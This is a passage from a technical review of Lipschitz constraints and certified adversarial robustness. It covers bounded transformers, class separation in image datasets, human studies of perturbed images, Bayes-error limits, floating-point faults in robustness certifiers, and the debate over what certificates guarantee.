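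Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the attention average from the token instead of adding it. The new token is x − η·(weighted average of Ay), where y runs over the tokens, A is a learned matrix and the weights come from the dot products of x with Ay. The average is the gradient of a convex function of x, so its slope in any direction is at least 0. The slope is also at most B², where B is the largest length of any Ay. If η is at most 2/B², the new token's slope stays between −1 and 1, so the update is 1-Lipschitz in x. The ReLU layers with a skip connection are 1-Lipschitz for the same reason.

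This limit of 1 applies when one token changes and the others stay fixed. Furuya and colleagues also prove that a finite constant exists for changes to the other tokens, but it depends on the size of the inputs and the number of layers. They show that such transformers can approximate a broad class of functions with these properties, but not whether training would find good ones.

### Bounded language models

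Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on language in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed layer normalisation, divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and limited the norms of all weight matrices after every training step. In a network with N layers, they replaced each skip connection with the weighted average ((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·g(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if g does.

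A small model with 2 million parameters and a constant below 2 predicted 60% of the next symbols correctly on Shakespeare's texts. The larger experiment used 145 million parameters and text from the internet:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% |
| Norms limited to 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Norms limited to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
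| Norms limited to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also trained on four times as much text as the baseline. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate, since any realistic margin divided by it is almost zero. The bound is probably also extremely loose. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues computed the bound by multiplying and adding the bounds of individual components, and left tighter methods to future work. It is therefore unclear whether a good language model needs such a large Lipschitz constant or whether only the bound is that large.

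These constants are not comparable with those of the image networks, because Newhouse and colleagues measure a change by the root mean square of the changes to each token's numbers and take the largest value over all tokens. Real text also changes by whole words or letters, so even a model with a constant of 10 would certify a text only if its margin were large enough to cover the distance between two tokens. Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring changes to the input in edits, which are insertions, deletions and replacements. For the text classifiers they study, one pass through the network gives a number of edits that cannot change the answer.

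*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) offers a new local Lipschitz bound for transformers. But as of October 2026, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. So far, Lipschitz limits on transformers have been more useful for stabilizing their training than for certifying their robustness. In the experiments on internet text, the modified model failed to train without weight limits.

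### One radius for every image

All the image classification benchmarks above use the same radius for every test image, so they cannot measure how robust a network is relative to its task. A certified radius of 0.141 gives a robustness ratio of 0.7 if the nearest image with a different correct label is 0.2 away, and 0.03 if it is 5 away, but both cases count equally towards LipNeXt's 73.2%.

Failures to certify are just as hard to interpret. The wide LipNeXt labels 11.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly but does not certify them at 36/255. Some of these images may be too close to another class for any accurate classifier to certify, while others may be far enough from every other class that a better network could certify them. The benchmarks also include only classification tasks, so they don't test the limits for numerical outputs.

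Most of the losses would need only a small change to train networks for robustness relative to the task. The required margin could be √2·L·c·ρ instead of √2·L·ε, where c·ρ is Chowdhury and Urner's radius for each example, ρ is the distance to the nearest example with a different label, and c is at most 1/2. One could also test existing networks against this radius without retraining them.

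## Measuring how much the task itself varies

Both ρ for labels and the task constant for numerical outputs are meant to describe the target function, but people usually have only examples of it, so their estimates can be too high or too low.

### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's classes). For every training image, and then for every test image, they found the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest of these distances in ℓ∞, next to the size of the attacks that researchers usually test.

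| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

A classifier can guarantee the same robustness radius around every training example only up to half the smallest distance between training examples with different labels. In every dataset, this limit is larger than the usual attack size, by a factor of 1.5 for SVHN and 18 for Restricted ImageNet.

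Yang and colleagues used a multiclass version of the distance-difference classifier to prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct everywhere within r of every input. They concluded that robustness and accuracy do not conflict on these tasks, and that robust networks lose accuracy because of how they are trained. In their experiments, the most robust networks had large gaps between training and test accuracy. For two of the training methods, adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed these gaps and improved accuracy both with and without attacks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize.

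The theorem applies to the images in the four datasets, but it applies to new images only if the full classes are also far apart.

### Why samples make a task look easy

Like ρ, the smallest distance between classes in a sample tends to be too large. The table shows signs of this. Test sets are smaller than training sets, so the test-to-training comparison covers fewer pairs, and its minimum is larger in all four datasets.

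With many input coordinates, the error can be very large. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent random values between 0 and 1, and its class depends only on whether the first value is above 1/2. The two classes touch, so their true separation is 0. Two random values differ by at most 0.9 with probability 0.99, so two random images are within 0.9 of each other in ℓ∞ with probability 0.99^3072, or about 4·10⁻¹⁴. A sample of 50,000 images contains 1.25 billion pairs, and the chance that any pair is that close is about 1 in 20,000, so the separation measured on this sample would almost certainly be more than 0.9. Photographs are much more alike than random images, so the error for them may be far smaller, but we can't tell how small from the measured distances alone.

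Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove the full classes are separated, but argue that close pairs must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. For CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images is within 0.062, twice the usual attack size, of a training image from another class. This implies with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.03% of new images would be that close. But an image can be far from the training images of every other class and even further from those of its own, so the distances do not guarantee that anyone can find the right classifier from the training set.

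### Slopes between examples

For numerical outputs, the obvious estimate of the task constant is the largest slope between two examples,

|yᵢ − yⱼ| / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

If the labels have no errors, this value is never above the task constant. By McShane's theorem, it is also the smallest constant with which any function can fit the examples. A model with this constant can therefore fit all the examples and still be much too flat for the task.

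Suppose the correct answer is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.51, and stays there. The task constant is 100. With examples at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, the largest slope between neighboring examples is 10, from 0.5 to 0.6. A model with a constant of 10 can fit all eleven examples, but its answer at 0.51 is then at most 0.1, when the correct answer is 1. Its true robustness ratio is 10, but the ratio calculated from the examples is 1.

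Label noise has the opposite effect. If noise makes the labels of two inputs 0.01 apart differ by 0.2, the measured slope between them is 20, even if the correct answer is constant. More data makes this worse. With evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1 and label errors of up to 0.1, the largest measured slope can reach about 20 for 100 inputs and 2,000 for 10,000.

If no label is off by more than e, one can correct for the noise by subtracting 2e from each difference between labels. The value

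(|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2e) / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

is never above the task constant. For e = 0.1, the pair with the apparent slope of 20 now gives 0, while two inputs 0.5 apart with labels that differ by 0.9 give 1.4. If the noise has no known limit, averaging helps. With a standard deviation of 0.1 in each label, the averages of 100 labels at each of two places 0.1 apart give a slope with a standard error of about 0.14. But if the 100 inputs at each place are spread out, averaging also smooths over steep sections, so the estimate is again too low. Examples alone cannot give an upper limit on the task constant, because the target could be arbitrarily steep between them.

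Wrong class labels make distances too small in the same way. SVHN contains one image twice with different labels, which makes its separation 0. Yang and colleagues got 0.094 after removing these two copies and one very noisy image from the 73,257 training examples. They report three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images in Restricted ImageNet. Removing obvious mistakes is reasonable, but removing images just because they are close to another class would make the classes look separated whether they are or not. A good alternative is to report the share of inputs within each distance of another class, as the margin rate does, because a few wrong labels hardly affect it. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found no standard way to measure separation.

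### Changes that alter people's answers

One can test these estimates by asking people at what distance from the original a modified image changes class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this for MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small changes that make a person see a different digit but leave a network's answer the same, a failure they call excessive invariance.

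Their program took a test image, searched for the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and moved the test image towards it within a fixed limit. It produced 100 images for each type of change. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new digit.

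| Change | Images that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |
| A few pixels changed by any amount (about 25 on average), by program | 55% |

All of the people gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits. At a limit of 0.4, the hand-made changes succeeded more than twice as often as the program's. The success rates are lower bounds on how many images can change class, since a better search could find more.

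Distances between examples can greatly overstate the task radius. Every MNIST test image is at least 0.812 from the nearest training image of another digit, so ρ is at least 0.812 and half of it is at least 0.406. Yet for 88% of the images altered by hand, the task radius is at most 0.4. Requiring robustness at radius c·ρ with c = 1/2 would force a network to keep its answer on images that people read as a different digit. The difference arises because MNIST contains only centred and cleaned-up digits. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large MNIST might not include the altered images, although people can read them easily. Whether Yang's conclusion holds for MNIST at these larger radii therefore depends on whether the task covers all readable digits or only those that could appear in the dataset.

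Tramèr and colleagues also tested a 2019 network with a certified accuracy of at least 87% for changes of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at this limit, the network's answer matched the original label for 96% but matched people's answer for only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the hand-made images, it agreed with people on 12%. This is a real case of a robustness ratio above 1, where the certificates are mathematically correct and prove that the network gives the wrong answer to many of these images.

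The same probably applies to newer networks. SortNet has a certified accuracy of 93.4% on MNIST at a distance of 0.3. If 21% of all test images can become another digit within that distance, as in the program's sample, then at least 14% of them are certified even though the network gives a wrong answer somewhere within that distance.

Undefended networks agreed with people on these images more often than adversarially trained networks did. Among the images that people relabelled after changes of up to 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people on 51% and one adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on 16%. After changes of up to 0.3, the figures were 33% and 0%, though from few images. Agreement fell as the training radius rose, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but not enough to match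 the undefended network.

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial task to explain why test accuracy does not reveal the problem. The correct label is the sign of one number in the input, which is always 1/2 or −1/2, so a change of 1/2 reaches the boundary. A second number, which is 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general, but its sign nearly always matches the label in the cleaned-up dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate on this dataset and stable for changes of up to 0.99. Its robustness ratio is therefore almost 2, which forces it to make mistakes on inputs outside the dataset. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels may play a similar role, since it helps to predict the digit 8 and small pixel changes barely affect it.

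### People and networks on attacked photographs

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why no network was close to perfect on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255 per pixel. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which has the form

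A/N^α + B/D^β + E

when the generated images are perfect. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. According to the fit, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Matching the human accuracy that they estimated would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their best network, which used more than 10²¹, was right on 73.71% of the attacked test images.

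Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that this network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four recognised the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 images were invalid. If people had correctly classified all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

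This is close to the predicted plateau, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Nobody checked the assumption about the 7,371 images, and the people tested all belonged to the research team. The attack was designed to mislead the network, and one designed to mislead people would probably lower their score. The plateau is also an extrapolation from networks with much lower accuracy.

The invalid images are better evidence about the task radius. In 39% of them, about 280 images or 2.8% of the test set, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A change of at most 0.031 was enough to make these images look like a different object. The nearest training image of another class is at least 0.220 away, so the distance in the dataset is about seven times too large as an estimate of the task radius. The other invalid images show no clear object, so they have no correct label and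 do not limit the task radius. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend removing invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

### Limits from overlapping classes

Even with perfect knowledge of a task, a classifier makes mistakes if the same input can belong to more than one class. The lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes error. Requiring robustness can raise this minimum. Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and their centres are 4 apart. The best classifier splits the space halfway between the centres and has an error of 2.3%. An attacker who can move every input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 raises the error to 6.7%, and a distance of 1 raises it to 15.9%. No other classifier does better under these attacks. *Adversarially Trained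 Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes proofs of such results and credits them to earlier work.

For real images, the distributions are unknown. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimated them from examples and calculated that no classifier could have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10. The best result from certified training rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. If the limit is right, later methods can improve on the 2023 result by at most 4.65 percentage points at the attack size they studied.

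Their argument spreads each input's label evenly over all the points an attacker could reach from it. Where the spread-out classes overlap, some points receive conflicting labels, and the Bayes error of the new distribution is at least as large as that of the original. But if the original classes are more than twice the attack size apart, they do not overlap after spreading, and the error does not rise. The limit therefore depends on the same unknown separation between classes.

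Zhang and Sun estimated the distributions with kernel density estimation, which replaces every example with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. The width of the bumps can determine the estimated Bayes error. For two examples of different classes at a distance of 1, normal bumps with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a Bayes error of less than one in a million. A standard deviation of 0.5 gives 16%, and 1 gives 31%. A few thousand examples per class in 3,072 dimensions provide little evidence of which width is right.

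Other methods give very different limits. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that used optimal transport, which matches examples of different classes, and found no unavoidable error on standard datasets at the usual attack sizes. These results are too optimistic because, like the measured separations, they treat the sample as the whole task. Bartoldson's invalid images suggest an unavoidable error of several percent at 8/255, which seems more plausible than zero or a third, although this estimate also depends on the judgement of a few people.

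The limit also depends on how robustness is defined. Zhang and Sun's strictest definition requires the classifier to agree with every label that could occur near an input. If every image had a 1% chance of a different label, the Bayes error would be 1%, but no classifier could be robust anywhere by this definition. They also derive a limit for the usual measure, which compares the classifier's answers on nearby inputs only with the label of the original image. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker requirement, which lets a small share of the possible changes alter the answer. The unavoidable error is then at least as large as it is under the strict requirement at a much smaller radius.

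### Adding safety requirements to an agent's task

The task constant also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that requiring an agent to be safe can raise this constant. Their theorem covers a simple control problem. At each step, the state x of a machine changes to Ax + Bu + Dw, where u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The agent's penalty is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the matrix Q specifies the task, for example by penalizing some deviations more than others. The agent chooses u = Kx, and the best matrix K depends on Q.

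The ordinary controller minimizes the expected penalty under random disturbances. The safe one minimizes the worst penalty that any disturbances of limited total size could cause. The Lipschitz constants in the theorem describe how fast K changes as Q changes. They do not describe how fast the action changes with the state. Under certain conditions, the constant for the safe controller is at least

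α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

times the constant for the ordinary one. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the extreme directions of A, B and R line up.

This factor can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, and then the theorem does not show that safety makes the mapping steeper. With a single state variable and B = R = 1, α is 1 and the factor is 1/(6|A|), which is 16.7 for A = 0.01, 1.7 for A = 0.1 and 0.83 for A = 0.2. The factor is large when A is small because the machine then returns to rest almost by itself, so the ordinary controller has little to do in any task and its constant is close to 0. One of the theorem's conditions excludes values of |A| above about 0.26 in this example. Others require that A, B and D are symmetric and that A, B, D and R all commute.

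In experiments on random systems with four state variables, the estimated constant was consistently larger for the safe controller, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold. Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe or an ordinary teacher and measured how much the agents' actions differed from the teacher's on new tasks.

| Setting | Error with ordinary teacher | Error with safe teacher |
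|---|---|---|
| Linear control | 33.8 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter, avoiding banned regions | 24.8 | 144.7 |
| Simulated quadcopter, coping with disturbances | 24.8 | 194.2 |
| Language model handling customer records | 16.9 | 25.9 |

On the training tasks, the two kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate. With the language model, for example, the imitation errors were 15.8 and 16.5. The safe behaviour is thus harder to transfer to new tasks in these settings. For the quadcopter and the language model, however, the evidence is imitation error, and Slutzky and colleagues rely on earlier work to link a large Lipschitz constant to poor generalization. They also tested only imitation, so agents that learn by trial and error might behave differently.

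The result matters for anyone who limits a model's Lipschitz constant. Suppose the mapping from tasks to ordinary controllers has a constant of 2 and the mapping to safe controllers has a constant of 10. A model limited to 2 can match the ordinary controllers exactly. The constant for the safe controllers is 5 times that limit, so the model must get some of them wrong, and a smoother model would be a less safe agent. Slutzky and colleagues suggest describing tasks so that their relationship to safe behaviour is simpler, which amounts to changing the distance between tasks.

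### One task, many distances

Brau and colleagues note that robustness is defined only relative to a chosen distance. The choice affects the ratio of the model's constant to the task's, as well as the two constants. Suppose the task is to give the average brightness of an image with 3,072 values. Changing every value by 0.1 changes the average by 0.1, so the task constant in ℓ∞ is 1. In ℓ2 it is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, because a large change to one value hardly affects the average. A model that returns only the first value has a constant of 1 under both distances. It is therefore as robust as the task in ℓ∞, where the ratio is 1, but about 55 times less robust in ℓ2.

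The measured separations have the same limitation. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 between two CIFAR-10 images guarantees only that their ℓ2 distance is at least 0.212. Half of that is 0.106, which is less than the common benchmark radius of 0.141. Photographs usually differ in many pixels, so their ℓ2 distances are likely to be much larger, but confirming this would require measuring them.

Neither ℓ2 nor ℓ∞ distance ranks image changes as people do. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, an ℓ2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size left the bird easy to recognise. A classifier that is stable for all changes of this size would still label the pineapple a goldfinch, but one with a smaller radius may change its label in response to the noise. The same conflict arises whenever the object is small, because covering it changes few pixels. For ℓ∞, they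 cite a case in which a pattern of 16/255 per pixel made a cat look like a shower curtain, while random changes of that size don't alter what an image shows.

An ideal distance would place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With this distance and one labelled image per class, anyone could classify a new image correctly without the network by finding the nearest labelled image.

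## Auditing the certificate in software and against real attacks

The proof of the margin certificate uses exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result. Float32, a common number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so one rounding can change a result by up to about 6 parts in 100 million.

This error is tiny, but a Lipschitz constant cannot account for it. In exact arithmetic, (1 + t) − 1 equals t, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. In float32, 1 + t rounds to 1 when t = 2⁻²⁴ and to 1 + 2⁻²³ when t is the next larger float32 value. A change of 2⁻⁴⁷ in the input therefore changes the output by 2⁻²³, a slope of about 17 million. Rounding affects both the network and the program that certifies it, and that program may also have bugs.

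### Faults in a certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe three faults in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo:

- The program could underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with very small weights.
- The check on individual outputs could issue a certificate when the scores were tied. A tie means that the input is exactly on a boundary, where the correct radius is 0.
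- Rounding could turn a small positive constant into 0, which gives every answer an unlimited radius.

To show that GloRo's code could underestimate Lipschitz constants, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45% and rescaled its weights, which left its answers essentially unchanged. The code then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Even if these included all 155 images that the network misclassified, at least 8,527 correctly classified images were not robust, so at most 13.2% of all the images were both correctly classified and robust.

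Whoever publishes a network chooses its weights, so a certifier must be correct for every possible set of weights, including ones that ordinary training would never produce.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker for proofs about the code. They proved that whenever the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input within ε of the original gets the same answer. The program uses exact fractions and bounds the spectral norms by Gram iteration, because power iteration approaches them from below. The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

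The stricter method hardly reduced the number of certificates. On an MNIST network trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for GloRo's code. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% were robust. The main drawback was computing time. The constants for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons took 19 hours to compute, after which each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

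### When the network itself rounds

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters. Lipschitz bounds are usually too high, and the excess might be enough to cover the rounding errors.

It does not always do so. Murray moved test images across a decision boundary and then searched back along the line for pairs of inputs very close to it. For each of three networks, he found 30 pairs in which the verified program certified one input although the rounded network gave the other a different answer. The distances depended on the number format:

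| Format | Significant binary digits | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | about 4·10⁻⁴ to 9·10⁻³ |
| float32 | 24 | about 4·10⁻⁸ to 2·10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 53 | about 10⁻¹⁶ to 5·10⁻¹⁵ |

The float32 radii are far too small to matter in practice. Murray also looked for false certificates on ordinary test images at the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found none for the original float32 networks. Most images pass the check by a margin much larger than the rounding errors.

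An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors larger. Murray altered networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave errors in floating point. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that distance that the network classified differently. On similarly altered networks, he refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. His search could have missed other false certificates.

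### Adding an error term

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. Let M be the computed gap between the winning score and a competing score, and K a Lipschitz constant for the exact difference between those scores. The answer is safe within ε if, for every competing class,

M − K·ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0.

At the original input, the exact network's gap is at least M − E_centre. Moving the input by up to ε lowers that gap by at most K·ε. At the new input, rounding can make the computed gap smaller than the exact one by at most E_ball. If M − E_centre − K·ε − E_ball is positive, the rounded network gives the same answer at the new input.

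The allowances come from a layer-by-layer calculation. If the values entering a layer are off by at most D, the values leaving it are off by at most αD + β. α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, and β covers the layer's own rounding errors, which grow with the size of the numbers it processes. The method also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

Solving for ε shows that rounding reduces the certified radius by about (E_centre + E_ball)/K. Murray does not report this loss directly, but his averages give an estimate. On EMNIST-ByClass, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, the allowance averaged 0.08 times K·ε at ε = 0.3, a loss of about 0.024. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 1.09 times K·ε at ε = 0.141, a loss of about 0.15. A typical CIFAR-10 image would need a radius of about 0.29 in exact arithmetic to keep a certificate at 0.141.

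The effect on the share of certified images varies just as much:

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the measured difference from its float32 values to replace part of the worst-case allowance. The loss is larger on CIFAR-10 than on EMNIST-ByClass. CIFAR-10 input vectors are longer, with a typical length of 29.2 compared with 10.6, and the required radius is smaller, so the rounding allowance is much larger relative to the change that the certificate must cover. The two networks have the same architecture, so network size does not explain the difference.

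In float64, the allowance did not reduce the number of certificates. In float16, it was so large that the method certified nothing, which is a problem for certifying large networks that run in low precision. Murray's method rejected every false certificate he had found and certified no images at the usual radii for the networks with altered weights. It was also much faster than using exact fractions, computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network in 19.5 seconds.

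Tobler's team verified their code but assumed that the network computes without rounding error. Murray allowed for rounding and checked his theorems with the proof assistant Rocq, but his Python program is unverified. His theory also does not yet cover some specialised hardware operations, which may round differently.

### Is a limited guarantee worth having?

Even a flawless certificate covers only changes up to a certain size in a chosen norm. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that includes all three developers of GloRo, defends such guarantees as a minimum requirement, because a network that changes its answer after an invisible alteration is unsafe where security matters, even if real attackers have other options.

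They also doubt that anyone could certify robustness to all changes that preserve an image's meaning, because nobody can define sameness of meaning precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Norms remain useful for some other changes, such as rotations, where a certificate can limit the angle. Unlike a defence tested against known attacks, a certificate also holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

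According to Mangal and colleagues, certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of that size, provided that the attacker starts from inputs like those in the test set. The bound holds because a network that is right at an input and certified there is right everywhere within ε, as long as the correct label is also constant within ε.

The condition on the correct label means that ε must not exceed the task radius. Mangal and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, and it probably holds for most images when ε is small. It fails for the MNIST images that people relabelled after pixel changes of up to 0.4. For those images, a certificate covering changes of that size guarantees that the network keeps the same label even where the correct label has changed.

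In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry about what users will conclude from a certificate. When a model is in use, its users don't know whether an attacker has already altered an input. They can't determine this from the certificate alone, because wrong answers can be certified too.

This objection is serious, but it does not apply to every attack. Suppose an attacker moved the original image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least ε. The original then lies within that radius and gets the same answer. GloRo networks decline to answer when the certified radius is smaller than ε, so two inputs within ε of each other never get different answers unless the network declines to answer one of them. An attacker can therefore get a certified wrong answer only by moving the image more than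 ε or by starting from an image the network already got wrong.

An attacker may easily exceed the certified limit, however. A certificate at radius 0.141 does not cover a change of 0.5 to a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can also benefit from changing the norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.3 on MNIST guarantees safety against ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.011, whereas Tramèr's experiments allowed 0.3 or 0.4. Cullen and colleagues fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections, which would make certification security theatre. They also say that certificates can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples cannot be, and they recommend restricting access to certificates. This does little against attackers who have the weights, since they can compute Lipschitz certificates themselves.

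Mangal and colleagues suggest rejecting inputs without a certificate or passing them to a person. Cullen and colleagues likewise consider a missing certificate the only reliable information that a user can act on. The two groups disagree about whether a partial guarantee does more good than harm, which depends on how users behave, and neither group measured that. The mathematics supports both Mangal's claim about average accuracy under limited attacks and Cullen's claim that a certificate does not show whether an individual answer is right.

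Cullen and colleagues also point out that a radius of 2 means little without context, because all the other clean samples might be within that distance of the input, or none might. The robustness ratio would provide this context if someone could measure the task radius.

### Counting edits in text

In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' certificates for text, a certified radius of 2 means that no two edits can change the answer. The calculation is like the one for images. If each edit changes the difference between two classes' scores by at most K, the winning class stays ahead as long as the number of edits is less than its margin divided by K.

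The same distance can measure how quickly the task's correct answer changes. If each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character, "I am happy" and "I am sad" are four edits apart. The string "I am sadpy" is two edits from both, so a classifier that gives them different answers cannot certify both at radius 2. In some tasks, a single edit can change the correct answer. Replacing one letter turns "I can now recommend it" into "I can not recommend it", so a sentiment classifier that is right about both cannot certify either at radius 1.

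As with images, distances between labelled examples give only an upper limit on the task radius. But a text has finitely many neighbours, unlike an image with real-valued pixels. With 26 letters and a space, a text of 100 characters has about 5,400 possible single edits. People could check a sample, or a program could pick out the edits most likely to change the meaning. Edit distance works well for typing errors but poorly for rewording, since replacing "happy" with "delighted" takes many edits but hardly changes the meaning.

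### Distances inside the network

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, object that no distance between texts can suit every task. Changing "happy" to "sad" matters for sentiment but not for a task about sentence structure. They therefore measure distances in one of the network's hidden layers. Let h(x) be the list of numbers in that layer for an input x. The volatility at x is the average, over other random examples x′, of

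|loss at x − loss at x′| / distance between h(x) and h(x′).

A network is knowledge continuous if its average volatility over all examples is below a chosen limit. Each pair of examples contributes the difference between their losses divided by the distance between their hidden representations. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, the pair contributes 0.4 when the representations are 2 apart and 80 when they are 0.01 apart. In the second case, the network represents the two examples almost identically but has a much lower loss on one of them.

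The definition uses the loss, so it already accounts for the correct answers. A perfect model has zero loss everywhere and therefore zero volatility, however steep the task is, which is why Sun and colleagues can say that knowledge continuity need not reduce accuracy. But a model that is equally wrong everywhere also has zero volatility, so the measure must be read together with accuracy.

The certificates are also weaker than Lipschitz certificates. Sun and colleagues limit only the probability that a change of a given size in the hidden layer has a large effect on the loss. This allows rare exceptions, which an attacker would look for. Users also cannot tell which changes to the text a radius in the hidden layer covers, unless there is a separate bound on how far an edit can move the hidden representation.

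The distance between differently labelled examples in the same hidden layer depends on the network as well as the task. If one network gives two texts with different correct labels the same hidden representation, the task radius at both is 0 in that layer, but another network may map them far apart. Robustness ratios measured this way are therefore not comparable between networks, whereas the edit distance between two texts is the same for every network.

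### Checking a claim of "k times more robust"

Suppose a developer claims that a model is at least k times more robust than its task. For numerical outputs, an auditor needs an upper bound on the model's Lipschitz constant and a lower bound on the task constant. For labels, the auditor needs a certified radius and an upper bound on the task radius at the same input, which any nearby input with a different correct label provides. A claim about labels must also state the share of inputs to which it applies. The auditor would then have to check four things:

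- The bound on the model must come from a proof that applies to the final weights. A training penalty, a sampled slope or an unfinished power iteration is not enough. If the constant is local, it must hold throughout the region that the claim covers.
- The arithmetic must be sound in both the certifier and the network. The claim should name the number format and the hardware, and include an allowance for rounding.
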